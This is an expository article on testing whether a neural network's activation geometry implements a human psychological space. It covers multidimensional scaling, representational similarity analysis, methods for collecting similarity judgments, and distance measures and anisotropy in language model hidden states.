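# Testing whether a neural network's activation space implements a psychological space, using similarity judgments

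## The question and the ideas behind it

People can judge how alike two things look, sound or taste, and since the early 1950s psychologists have turned such judgments into maps in which similar things lie close together. An artificial neural network produces a pattern of activity for each input, and some of these patterns are more alike than others. Researchers now compare the distances between these patterns with the distances on the human map. When the two sets of distances agree, some researchers conclude that the network's activity implements the map. Whether agreement supports that conclusion depends partly on how the researchers obtained the distances and partly on what "implements" means.

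Take four colors. A group of people rates every pair for dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 10, and a researcher averages the ratings. A network trained to classify photographs then processes the same four color patches. The researcher records the activity of the units (the network's simple computing elements) in one layer and calculates how far apart the activity patterns for each pair of colors lie. The results might look like these invented figures:

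| Pair | People's average rating | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2 | 0.10 |
| green–blue | 4 | 0.35 |
| orange–green | 6 | 0.60 |
| red–blue | 7 | 0.50 |
| red–green | 8 | 0.90 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 1.10 |

The pairs are in nearly the same order in both columns. Only orange–green and red–blue have swapped places, and the rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means the orderings are identical.

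Strictly, the researcher has shown only that six numbers from people and six numbers from a network rise and fall together. The implementation claim is much stronger. It says that the network's activity patterns realize people's color space and that the network uses the distances in it, so that it treats orange much like red *because* the two patterns are close together. The correlation could occur even if this claim were false. The network might respond to some other property of the patches, such as lightness, that happens to rank these six pairs much as people do. Or the distances might be there, but the later layers don't use them.

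### Psychological spaces

In a psychological space, the distance between two items reflects how dissimilar observers, usually a group of human participants, judge them to be. Researchers can't observe such a space directly, so the first problem was how to infer one from behavior.

Traditional methods for measuring sensation required the experimenter to know the relevant dimensions beforehand and to scale each one separately. In *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects* (1950), the psychologist Warren Torgerson pointed out that often nobody knows the dimensions, or even how many there are. He therefore asked observers only about similarity. In the method of triads, an observer sees three items and says which of two is more like the third. The proportions of answers over many triads yield an estimate of how far apart each pair lies. His *Multidimensional Scaling*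 (1952) describes the whole procedure in three steps. The first estimates these distances, the second fixes the zero point of the distance scale, and the third finds how many dimensions the distances require and where each item sits.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is now the general name for methods that place items in a space of few dimensions so that the distances fit the given dissimilarities. Torgerson first tried it on colors, where the right answer was already known. In the 1951 report *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling*, the two dimensions recovered from observers' judgments agreed very well with the scales of the Munsell system, a standard ordering of colors by hue, lightness and strength. This is good evidence that MDS can find an existing structure, but weaker evidence that every map it produces corresponds to something in the observers, since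 it will return a map for almost any table of numbers.

Roger Shepard showed in 1962 that, given enough items, the order of the dissimilarities from smallest to largest can determine the arrangement, without exact numbers. A psychological space can also do more than summarize the ratings, because its distances can predict how a learned response generalizes to other stimuli. A person or animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will respond to similar ones too, and Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, credit Shepard's 1957 work with explaining this generalization by the similarity between stimuli.

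Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, built a theory of concepts on spaces of this kind. *Concept Formation* (1994), an early report from Lund, describes a conceptual space as a geometric structure in which researchers can formulate and test rules for sorting things into categories, and applies the idea to the shapes of shells. In the developed theory, a conceptual space consists of domains such as color, size and weight, each with its own geometry. A natural category is a convex region, which means that if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. A simple way to produce such regions is to choose a prototype for each category, such as the most typical red and the most typical orange, and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. This divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, whose cells are always convex.

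In the color example, if distances in people's color space also determine where red ends and orange begins, a network that implements the space should reproduce both the similarity ratings and the borders between colors.

### Activation spaces and their distances

A layer with 500 units defines a space with 500 axes, one per unit, called the layer's activation space. When the network processes the red patch, each unit's activity gives one coordinate, and together the coordinates specify a single point. Neuroscientists describe brain regions in the same way, with one axis per neuron. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) argue that the nature of a representation is defined by its geometry, which is essentially the pattern of distances among the points for a set of items.

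To get at that pattern, a researcher needs a measure of distance. A popular one is the correlation distance,

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the list of activities that item i causes and r is the ordinary correlation between two such lists, taken across the units. The distance is 0 when the two patterns correlate perfectly, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when one is the exact opposite of the other. The researcher then enters the distances in a square table whose rows and columns both list the items. This table is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It has zeros along the diagonal, because no item differs from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so N items give N(N − 1)/2 separate values. Four colors give six. For 96 images, as Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, notes, there are 4,560.

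The observers' averaged dissimilarity ratings fill a table of the same form as the network's. The observers' table is the reference RDM, and the network's is the model RDM.

Two systems can carry the same information and still differ in geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit discuss a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger in which activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, formed a distinct cluster for each color, which indicates that a decoder could identify the color from that activity. The clusters in V4, a later visual area, were arranged as in perceptual color space, but those in V1 were not. A network's success at telling colors apart is therefore no evidence that it arranges them as people do, which is why distances need to be measured.

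### Comparing relations instead of parts

The two spaces can't be compared axis by axis, because dissimilarity ratings come without axes and an individual unit of a network has no counterpart in people's judgments. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary. Reordering them changes each point's list of coordinates but not the distances between points.

The distances can still be compared because both tables refer to the same items. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces the idea with two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo in Brazil. They differ enormously in area but could still have similar layouts. We can ask whether the station, the university and the city hall are arranged similarly in both cities without matching the streets of one to the streets of the other.

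Shepard and Susan Chipman made this a principle about minds in 1970. They had people judge how similar pairs of US states are in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely. They proposed that an internal state need not resemble the object it represents. The state for a square does not have to be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. They called this a second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among the things they represent.

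In 1998 the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman built a theory of visual representation on the principle. He proposed that the visual system represents how similar shapes are to one another, rather than reconstructing the geometry of each object. It can do this with a fairly simple mechanism, which he called a chorus of prototypes. Each of a small number of detectors responds most strongly to its own reference shape, and more weakly the more a stimulus differs from it. The list of responses locates any shape, including a new one, by its similarity to the reference shapes. Balkenius and Gärdenfors point out that such a code approximately preserves the distances between the original stimuli and mostly preserves the borders between categories.

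Soon afterwards, this line of work extended to artificial networks. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recounts that in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden units of different networks by correlating the dissimilarities among their activity patterns. Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned this comparison into a general method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted neuroscientists to be able to compare brain recordings, behavior and computational models without matching each unit of a model to a recording channel.

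Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs). *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: estimate the activity pattern for each item, compute the dissimilarity of every pair, compare the two matrices, and estimate how uncertain the result is. The method is widely used, and *The topology of representational geometry* puts the citations of the 2008 paper that introduced it at more than 3,300.

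Shepard and Chipman's 1970 principle relates a system's internal states to the world, whereas an RSA score, introduced in 2008, relates one system to another. If a network and a group of people each mirror the similarities among colors, their RDMs will correlate, but the correlation by itself does not establish that either system represents colors by means of those similarities.

### How a psychological space could arise from a neural one

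The implementation claim needs an account of what would make it literally true. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give the clearest one, for brains. They distinguish a neural space with very many dimensions from a psychological space with few, and propose that the psychological space emerges from the neural one by reducing the number of dimensions while preserving similarities, and with them the relevant categories.

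Their simplest example comes from movement. Each neuron in a certain part of the motor cortex responds most strongly before movements in one direction. If we draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with longer arrows for more active neurons, and add up the arrows, we get a single arrow called the population vector, which corresponds to the direction of the coming movement. This reduces hundreds of activity values to two or three numbers. The reduction preserves similarity because activity patterns that are similar in the large space (separated by a small angle) also produce similar arrows in the small one.

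In a case closer to perception, Young and Yamane recorded from many neurons in the visual cortex of macaques looking at faces, and applied MDS to the responses. Two dimensions captured most of the variation in each of two brain regions, and faces that lay close together shared features such as general shape and amount of hair. Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that this map "may correspond" to the monkey's psychological face space. The "may" is needed because the map was based only on neural responses, not on the monkeys' own similarity judgments. They also think the experiment determined the number of dimensions, and that the monkeys might well have used more than two if they had needed to tell other faces apart.

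Two spaces can have the same number of dimensions but different structures. For example, humans have three types of cone cell in the retina, and psychological color space also has three dimensions. But the space of cone responses is shaped like a cube, while psychological color space is shaped like a double cone, with white and black at the tips and a circle of hues around the middle. Nothing at the level of the receptors corresponds to that circle, so some later process has to reshape the distances between colors.

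The same idea applies to artificial networks. A layer would implement people's color space if some mapping reduced its hundreds of dimensions to three while keeping similar colors close and preserving the category borders. No single unit would have to represent hue. Balkenius and Gärdenfors add that scientists perform this reduction to see the low-dimensional space, while the brain works with the full pattern of neural activity and never needs to reduce it. In their account, the space matters because similar perceptions should lead to similar actions, and a code that keeps similar things close makes the mapping from perception to action easy to learn. This is a plausible reason for brains to have such codes, but it does not establish that any particular system relies on them. Balkenius and Gärdenfors acknowledge that the neural representations corresponding to most psychological spaces are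 unknown.

### From the correlation to the claim

Kriegeskorte wrote in 2009 that if a brain region's RDM closely resembles the RDM from behavior, the region's representation "might play a role" in producing that behavior. Others have drawn bolder conclusions from similar evidence. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) cite Cichy and colleagues, who inferred from matching RDMs in networks and human visual cortex that the demands of object recognition cause the brain's visual hierarchy to emerge. Dujmović and colleagues grant that many researchers use "similar representations" merely as shorthand for similar geometries, but readers can easily take it to mean similar mechanisms.

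To get from the 0.94 in the color example to the implementation claim, a researcher needs five premises.

1. The judgments reveal the observers' space. Ratings shift with the task and the context, and they sometimes break rules that distances must obey, as when people find A more like B than B like A.
2. The model RDM captures the network's geometry. Different distance measures can give different geometries for the same activity, and which measures pick up behaviorally meaningful differences is, according to *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), still an open question.
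3. The match is better than chance and comes near the noise ceiling, the highest score that even a perfect model could expect, given how much observers disagree. A score can be far above chance and still leave most of the structure in the judgments unexplained.
4. No other feature explains the match. Two systems that operate on completely different features of the stimuli can, as Dujmović and colleagues stress, have highly correlated geometries.
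5. The network uses the distances. A researcher can compute an RDM from any activity at all, whereas representing something implies, for van den Bosch and colleagues, that the activity serves some computation or at the very least carries information.

These premises are not fully independent, because the choice of distance measure also affects what researchers could infer about mechanism from a match. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that different similarity measures pick out different mechanisms as the ones networks and brains share, and that RSA provides no way to decide which of them matters for recognizing objects. If that is right, switching measures may change both the score and the hypothesis about what the network and the observers have in common.

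## Measuring the observers' space from their similarity judgments

A reference RDM for n items needs n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities, which is 45 for ten items, 1,225 for fifty and 4,950 for a hundred. Few people will complete thousands of comparisons, so researchers collect the dissimilarities with several tasks that require different amounts of effort. The tasks don't all measure quite the same thing, which complicates the premise that judgments reveal the observers' space.

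### Four ways to fill the table

The color example used pairwise rating. If observers rate similarity instead of dissimilarity, the researcher subtracts each average from the top of the scale. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) analyzed similarity ratings for 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. Each category has 7,140 pairs, and 71,400 ratings gave only about ten per pair. When they randomly split the ratings for each pair into two halves, the two tables correlated at .89 for animals but only .59 for fruits and .64 for vegetables. Such low agreement also lowers the noise ceiling.

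Ratings can also drift over a long session. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that the observer no longer sees the earlier pairs, so they may use a 6 for a different degree of similarity late in the session than at the start.

In the odd-one-out task, the observer sees three items and picks the one that fits least. Given red, orange and blue, most people would pick blue, which counts as evidence that red and orange are similar. To fill in the table, the researcher calculates how often the observer picked the third item across all trials containing a given pair. One minus that proportion is the pair's dissimilarity. Observers don't have to use a rating scale, but the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items, and a hundred items make 161,700 triplets. Researchers with large sets therefore collect a small fraction of the triplets and use a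 model to estimate the rest.

Arranging items on a screen is much faster. The observer drags pictures into an arena, putting similar ones close together, and the computer measures the distance between every pair. A single screen of 36 pictures yields 630 distances. But a flat screen can't represent every set of dissimilarities. Four equally dissimilar items, for example, would form a tetrahedron, and no flat arrangement can keep all six distances equal. Kriegeskorte and Mur address this by having the observer arrange many subsets. The first trial shows all the items, and later trials show those whose dissimilarities are still the least certain, often ones that ended up crowded together. The observer spreads each subset over the whole arena, and the program rescales the distances from each trial and averages them across trials.

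The last task is forced choice from a list. The observer sees a cue word with a set of candidates and picks the ones most closely related to it. The researcher counts how often each candidate was chosen for each cue, which gives every cue a row of counts. The rows are then compared, usually by their cosine, which is 1 when two rows have the same proportions and 0 when they have no choices in common. By this measure, *dog* and *wolf* are similar if observers pick the same candidates for both, even if nobody picks *wolf* for *dog*.

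Arranging items together and judging them in pairs gave similar results in a small check by Kriegeskorte and Mur. Four people judged 12 shapes, and the table from repeated arrangements correlated at .85 to .89 with tables from two methods in which people judged each pair separately. The agreement was far weaker in a much larger collection. Robbins, Hout and colleagues (2025), in *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, had more than 300 people arrange 1,200 pictures from 20 categories, which make 719,400 pairs, so that each pair appeared together in at least three arrangements. They then asked other people to rate some of the pairs directly. Within a category, the distances and the ratings had a median correlation of only about .20, ranging from .04 for birds to .40 for candy. They suggest this may be partly because people saw birds among kettles and teddy bears in the arrangements,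 which may have left them little reason to separate one bird from another. A table like this is therefore poor evidence about which two birds people find most alike, although it is good evidence that they find birds unlike kettles.

### From the table to a map

However well MDS places the items, their distances rarely fit the table perfectly. The remaining misfit is called stress. In the version that Joseph Kruskal published in 1964, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities, it is

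S = √[ Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² ],

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map. The d̂ᵢⱼ are the numbers closest to those distances that put all the pairs in the order of the original dissimilarities. If the map already has every pair in the right order, the two are identical and the stress is 0.

The invented color ratings from the previous section show how this determines the number of dimensions. The four colors can't fit on a line. Orange and blue, the most dissimilar pair, would have to be at the ends, with red next to orange. Red would then lie between orange and green, making the red–green distance shorter than the orange–green distance, but people rated it as larger (8 against 6). The colors do fit on a plane. With orange at (0, 0), red at (2, 0), green at (0, 5) and blue at (3.5, 5), all six distances are in the right order. Many other placements would also give the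 right order, because four items constrain a plane very little.

With real data the choice is less clear. An extra dimension never makes the best possible fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Marjieh and colleagues used four dimensions, the smallest number that brought the stress below 0.2 for all their data. *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing* applies a cutoff of 0.1 instead. Robbins and colleagues used ten dimensions although their plot of the fit bent at four, partly because their earlier work suggested that too many dimensions do less harm than too few. *If painters give you lemons, squeeze the knowledge out of them* uses a more principled check, comparing the stress with that of randomly shuffled data. The reported number of dimensions is therefore partly the researcher's decision. RSA can avoid this decision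 because the raw dissimilarities can go straight into the reference RDM without a map.

### Distance and generalization

Shepard's 1987 law gives the link between distance and generalization a definite form. If a stimulus has turned out to have some consequence, the tendency to expect the same consequence from another stimulus falls off roughly exponentially with the distance d between them in psychological space:

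g(d) = e^(−kd),

where k sets how quickly it falls.

The law follows from an assumption about what the learner is trying to work out. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, describe a learner who takes the first stimulus to belong to a "consequential" region of unknown location, size and shape. Suppose a berry has made an animal ill, and berries vary along one dimension. If the harmful region is an interval of length s that could lie anywhere around the first berry, the chance that it also covers a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. The animal doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible lengths, weighted by their probability p(s):

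g(d) = ∫ p(s)(1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity.

Whatever p(s) is, this curve can only get shallower as d grows. If p(s) = k²s·e^(−ks), which makes very short and very long regions rare, the integral is exactly e^(−kd).

If similarity ratings follow the same curve, equal differences in rating do not correspond to equal distances in the space. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 covers the same distance as a drop from 0.2 to 0.1. Small errors in the ratings of very dissimilar items therefore become large errors in distance.

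Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on their photographs. Besides the similarity ratings, they collected 390,819 judgments from 2,406 people on questions such as how likely one animal is to have an invented enzyme if another animal has it. An exponential curve fitted both kinds of judgment better than a straight line in all three categories. For the similarity ratings, it explained 85 percent of the variance for animals (compared with 78 percent for the line), 58 percent for fruits (44 percent) and 65 percent for vegetables (51 percent). A quadratic curve did almost as well, so the data are stronger evidence that the relationship is curved than that it is exponential.

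In each of these tests, however, the map came from the same judgments that the curve described. MDS builds in the curve's decline but not its shape. Whether one space underlies both behaviors is a separate question. The similarity ratings correlated with the enzyme judgments at .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and .36 for vegetables. Noise partly explains why these correlations aren't higher, since random halves of the enzyme judgments for vegetables correlated at only .19. The two tasks probably draw on much of the same information, but these figures don't establish that they use identical distances.

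### Where judgments break the rules of distance

Distances obey three rules. Nothing is closer to an item than the item itself, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A (symmetry), and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that similarity obeys any of them. His *Features of Similarity* (1977) contains the best evidence against symmetry. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. That preference might only reflect style, so he also had two groups of 77 people rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. The two groups saw each pair in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

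The effect occurs with letters as well as sentences. In another experiment, 32 people briefly saw two letters, one of which they knew in advance, and said whether the two were the same. They mistook the other letter for the known one 17.1 percent of the time when it formed part of the known letter, as F forms part of E, and 12.4 percent of the time when the known letter formed part of it.

Tversky proposed replacing distances with features. If A and B are the sets of features of items a and b, then

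S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. People concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so its own distinctive features count for more (α is greater than β). The students knew many more distinctive things about China than about North Korea, which is why the similarity suffered more when China was the subject.

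Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is weaker. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If the dissimilarities are 2, 2 and 9, they violate the inequality because 9 is more than 2 + 2. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add 5 to every number, and the resulting 7, 7 and 14 just satisfy the inequality. Tversky accepted that such examples don't necessarily refute it. He also accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

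The more practical problem for RSA is that the usual procedures hide violations. An RDM cannot record an asymmetry, so Marjieh and colleagues had to combine the enzyme judgments for the two directions into a single value. Arrangements on a screen hide even more, because distances on a flat surface are always symmetric and always satisfy the triangle inequality, even if the observer's similarity judgments do not. A map that fits a set of arrangements well is therefore hardly evidence that people's judgments come from distances. Pairwise ratings are a better test, provided the researcher collects both orders and looks at the differences before averaging the ratings.

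### Similar in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the more basic objection that saying two things are similar means little until someone says in what respect. At an airport check-in, a bystander might group the suitcases by color and shape, the pilot by weight and the passengers by destination, and none of them would be wrong.

Tversky found that even the other options offered can change people's similarity judgments. When people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 percent and Hungary rose to 60 percent. He concluded that the options change which features matter. Some of the shift may have a simpler cause, though, because Norway could take choices from Sweden just as Poland had taken them from Hungary. The Scandinavian share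 fell only from 49 percent for Sweden alone to 40 percent for Sweden and Norway combined.

The standard reply keeps the space but lets its dimensions stretch. Each dimension m gets an attention weight wₘ, and the distance becomes

d(i, j) = √[ Σ wₘ(xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)² ],

where xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m. The pilot gives a large weight to heaviness and almost none to color. Kriegeskorte and Mur, who defend the geometric model along these lines, add that the order in which items appear can also affect the weights, which would explain the asymmetries. The Jamaica example then stops being a paradox. Location has a high weight when people compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics has a high weight when they compare Cuba with Russia. Each comparison obeys the triangle inequality under its own weights, and the violation appears only when someone combines distances from different weightings.

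This defense is reasonable, but if the weights can change with every question, the model can accommodate almost any judgments unless something besides the judgments determines the weights. Changing weights also mean that there is no single correct reference RDM. Kriegeskorte and Mur acknowledge that an RDM pooled over several contexts can be a compromise between different RDMs. A network that implements such a space would have to reproduce how the distances change with the task, and matching one RDM doesn't test that.

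In *Understanding the representational geometry of psychological and neural spaces across multiple similarity* (Gamba, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, 2025), people rated pairs of objects on eight properties: general similarity, dissimilarity, animacy, shape, color, category, preference and fear. The preprint of the study, *Assessing psychological, neural and AI-based representational geometries across multiple similarity properties*, reports ratings for 280 objects, whereas the earlier conference abstract gives 280 as the number of pairs. The eight sets of ratings fell into three separate spaces. One combined several object features with general similarity, another reflected emotional evaluations, and the third contained only color.

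Goodman was right that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared, but the respects people use don't vary endlessly. When people rate similarity without further instructions, they seem to use a fairly consistent mixture of object features. That mixture is a legitimate target for a network, but it isn't the only psychological space of the objects. A network could match it closely and still arrange the same objects quite differently from people by color or by how frightening they are.

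### What the average conceals

Almost every reference RDM is an average over observers, and an average can describe a space that no observer has. Suppose the items are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Half the observers judge only by color, rating items of the same color 0 apart and items of different colors 10 apart. The other half do the same with shape. In the averaged table, items that differ in one property are 5 apart and items that differ in both are 10 apart. These distances exactly fit a two-dimensional space in which differences in color and shape add up, although each observer used only one dimension. A network that encodes both properties would match the average perfectly without matching any of the observers.

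The differences between people are stable. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, review studies in which people agreed with their own earlier answers about a concept substantially more than with other people's. In one brain-imaging study they cite, patterns specific to a person explained over 30 percent of the variance in that person's responses and less than 2 percent in anyone else's. They argue that average differences between pairs of people hide this structure. In their own study of 125 people's definitions, they found a reliable component specific to the individual, though the size of the effect may be different for similarity ratings.

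The obvious way to avoid averaging is to build a separate table for each observer, but a large set of items often has too many pairs for one person to judge. In the enzyme task, each participant gave at most 200 judgments, less than 3 percent of the 7,140 pairs in a category. Robbins and colleagues ruled out a form of MDS that gives each person their own version of the space because it would have required everyone to judge every pair. So with large sets of items, researchers often average because they have no complete individual tables to compare.

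### When the inner states are visible too

Researchers can check the map built from a language model's similarity judgments against the model's inner states, which they cannot do with people. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used this in *From Associations to Activations* to test how much of a system's inner geometry its behavior reveals. They studied 5,000 common English nouns and eight openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

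The models did two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two candidates most similar or closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared exactly once as a candidate. In the free-association task, a model responded to each cue 126 times, with five words each time. In total, the researchers collected 12.5 million forced-choice trials and 5 million free-association trials. They counted how often the models gave each answer to each cue, reduced the influence of answers that were common for many cues, and compared the cues' rows of counts by cosine.

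For the inner side, they recorded each noun's hidden state (the list of activity values that the model computes for the word at a given layer) and calculated the cosine between every two nouns, layer by layer. Because a word's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, they did this in four settings: averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, in a question about the word's meaning, and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. The final step was ordinary RSA. These are the correlations with a model's hidden-state similarities, averaged over models, layers and settings:

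| Compared with the model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | .74 |
| The model's own forced choices | .43 |
| FastText, a standard set of word vectors | .20 |
| The model's own free associations | .18 |
| BERT, an older language model | .11 |

The model's own choices thus share about 18 percent of the variance with its hidden-state similarities, and its free associations only 3 percent. Other models' hidden states predict those similarities far better than the model's own behavior in the experiment does. Behavior could not be expected to match their score of .74, which comes from comparing hidden states with hidden states, but the score suggests that most of the geometry is common to all these models. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities for new words, the other models' hidden states and the two sets of word vectors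 together explained 57 percent of the variance. Adding the forced choices raised this by about two percentage points, and adding the free associations raised it by 0.2.

The most useful result for anyone studying people is that similarities measured by forced choice matched the same models' hidden states more than twice as well as those measured by free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the density of the data. In forced choice, every cue draws on the same vocabulary, while free associations scatter over many thousands of words, so two related cues may share few answers. Sparse data could also cause a weak match between a network and a human map, and researchers should rule this out before concluding that the network's space differs from people's.

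Even with over 1.5 million trials per model, the better task, forced choice, recovered only part of the geometry. One reason may be that the task mixes likeness with association, which the hidden states may encode differently. The example in its instructions gives both *cat* and *leash* as answers for *dog*. Another reason may be that a model has no single inner geometry to recover. The mean correlation for forced choice ranged from .08 for one model in ordinary sentences to .55 for another in the forced-choice instructions. The correlation peaked about 30 percent of the way through the layers when the text focused on the word, and about 72 percent of the way through when the researchers averaged over sentences.

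The correlation of .43 may therefore depend on more than how accurately behavior measures distances. The cosine reflects everything a layer encodes about a noun, including information that may play no part in choosing between *cat* and *leash*. If the choices depend on only some of that information, they could reflect the relevant distances quite accurately and still correlate poorly with distances over the whole layer.

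## Measuring the geometry of a network's activations

Each distance in a model RDM is between two vectors, which list the activations that two items produce. Most trained networks produce the same activations each time they process the same input, so there is little of the noise found in human ratings. The uncertainty comes mainly from the researcher's choices about where to record, in what context, and how to measure distance.

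### From an input to a vector

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) compares large language models' activations with people's judgments of colors, tones, tastes and emotions. Singh and Chopra put each color's hex code into a minimal prompt, such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" for a dark red. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. They analyzed the last token's hidden state separately at each layer.

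The last token is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so only the final position can reflect the whole prompt. But the model also predicts the next token from this position, so the vector may reflect how the sentence should continue as much as it reflects the color.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, instead combined all the tokens of a color description such as "dark green", taking either the average or the maximum of each unit's activity. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged only over the pieces of the word they were studying. When every prompt starts with the same words, averaging over the whole prompt makes all the items look more alike by cosine, because those words have identical hidden states for every item and so add the same vector to every average.

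Image networks require a similar decision about position. A convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole image, has a grid of activity values for each detector. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, flattened these grids into one long vector. The same red patch can then give quite different vectors on the left and right of the image. Averaging each detector's values over the grid largely removes that difference but also discards information about where things are.

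Context matters most for words, since "bank" has different hidden states in a sentence about loans and a sentence about rivers. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general vector but mixes senses and topics. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the choice of context affected both which layer matched behavior best and how closely the models agreed with each other. A model's hidden-state similarities correlated at about .80 with those of the other models when the text focused on the word, but only at .57 when the researchers averaged over 50 sentences.

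### Three distances

Let xₖ and yₖ be the activity of unit k for two items, x̄ and ȳ the averages over all units, and ‖x‖ the length of the vector, √(Σxₖ²). These are the most common distances:

| Distance | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²] | Any shift that is the same for all items |
| Cosine | 1 − Σxₖyₖ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | The length of each vector |
| Correlation | 1 − Σ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ ‖y − ȳ‖) | The length and the average activity of each vector |

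Suppose three items produce the activations x = (1, 2, 3), y = (2, 4, 6) and z = (3, 4, 5) across three units. The Euclidean distance from x to y is 3.74, but their cosine distance is 0 because y is x doubled. From x to z, which is x with 2 added to every unit, the Euclidean distance is 3.46 and the cosine distance is 0.017. The correlation distance is 0 for both pairs because it is unaffected by either change.

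Whether to ignore a vector's length depends on what the length encodes. If a layer responds to pale red and vivid red with the same pattern at different strengths, the cosine distance between the two colors is zero. Euclidean distance separates them, but a few very strong responses can dominate the whole table of distances. Loyola and colleagues consider cosine distance appropriate for vectors that the network has already normalized. If all vectors have length 1, both distances rank the pairs in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance.

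### The narrow cone

Cosine distance depends on angles measured from the origin, the point where every unit's activity is zero. In language models, most vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Vectors pointing in random directions would have an average cosine near 0, but *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of .86 to .99 for random pairs at the layers it examines. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), even unrelated questions had average cosines above .90 in several models of the Qwen family.

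One explanation for these cones is the way training affects rare tokens. At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the update lowers the probability of the tokens that did not come next. A rare token hardly ever comes next, so its vector gets much the same push again and again, and the vectors of rare tokens drift in a shared direction. Godey and colleagues reviewed this account and found that it can't fully explain the cones. Models that work with characters or bytes should largely escape the problem, yet they also had cones, and some were narrower. Most of the speech models and several of the image models built as transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also had cones, while most convolutional image networks did not.

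Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention, the step in which a transformer weights information from different positions, is the cause. When they added a large shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the weights became more concentrated on a few positions. In a BERT model, the drift and the concentration developed together during training. This fits their explanation but doesn't show which caused the other.

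Researchers usually deal with the cone by mean-centering, which means subtracting the average vector of all N items from each item before taking cosines:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ.

The cone can affect RSA because it can change the order of the pairs, not just add a constant to every entry, which a correlation between two tables would ignore. For example, four items might lie at (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0). The first two are 2 units apart, and so are the last two. Measured from the origin, the first pair has a cosine distance of 0.02, but the last pair has a distance of 0 because (11, 0) and (9, 0) point in the same direction. After we subtract the mean, (10, 0), both pairs have the maximum cosine distance of 2.

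*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* instead corrects by subtracting the average cosine of unrelated pairs. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't change the order of pairs within a layer, so it wouldn't fix this RDM. Correlation distance doesn't remove the cone either, because it subtracts each item's average over units instead of each unit's average over items.

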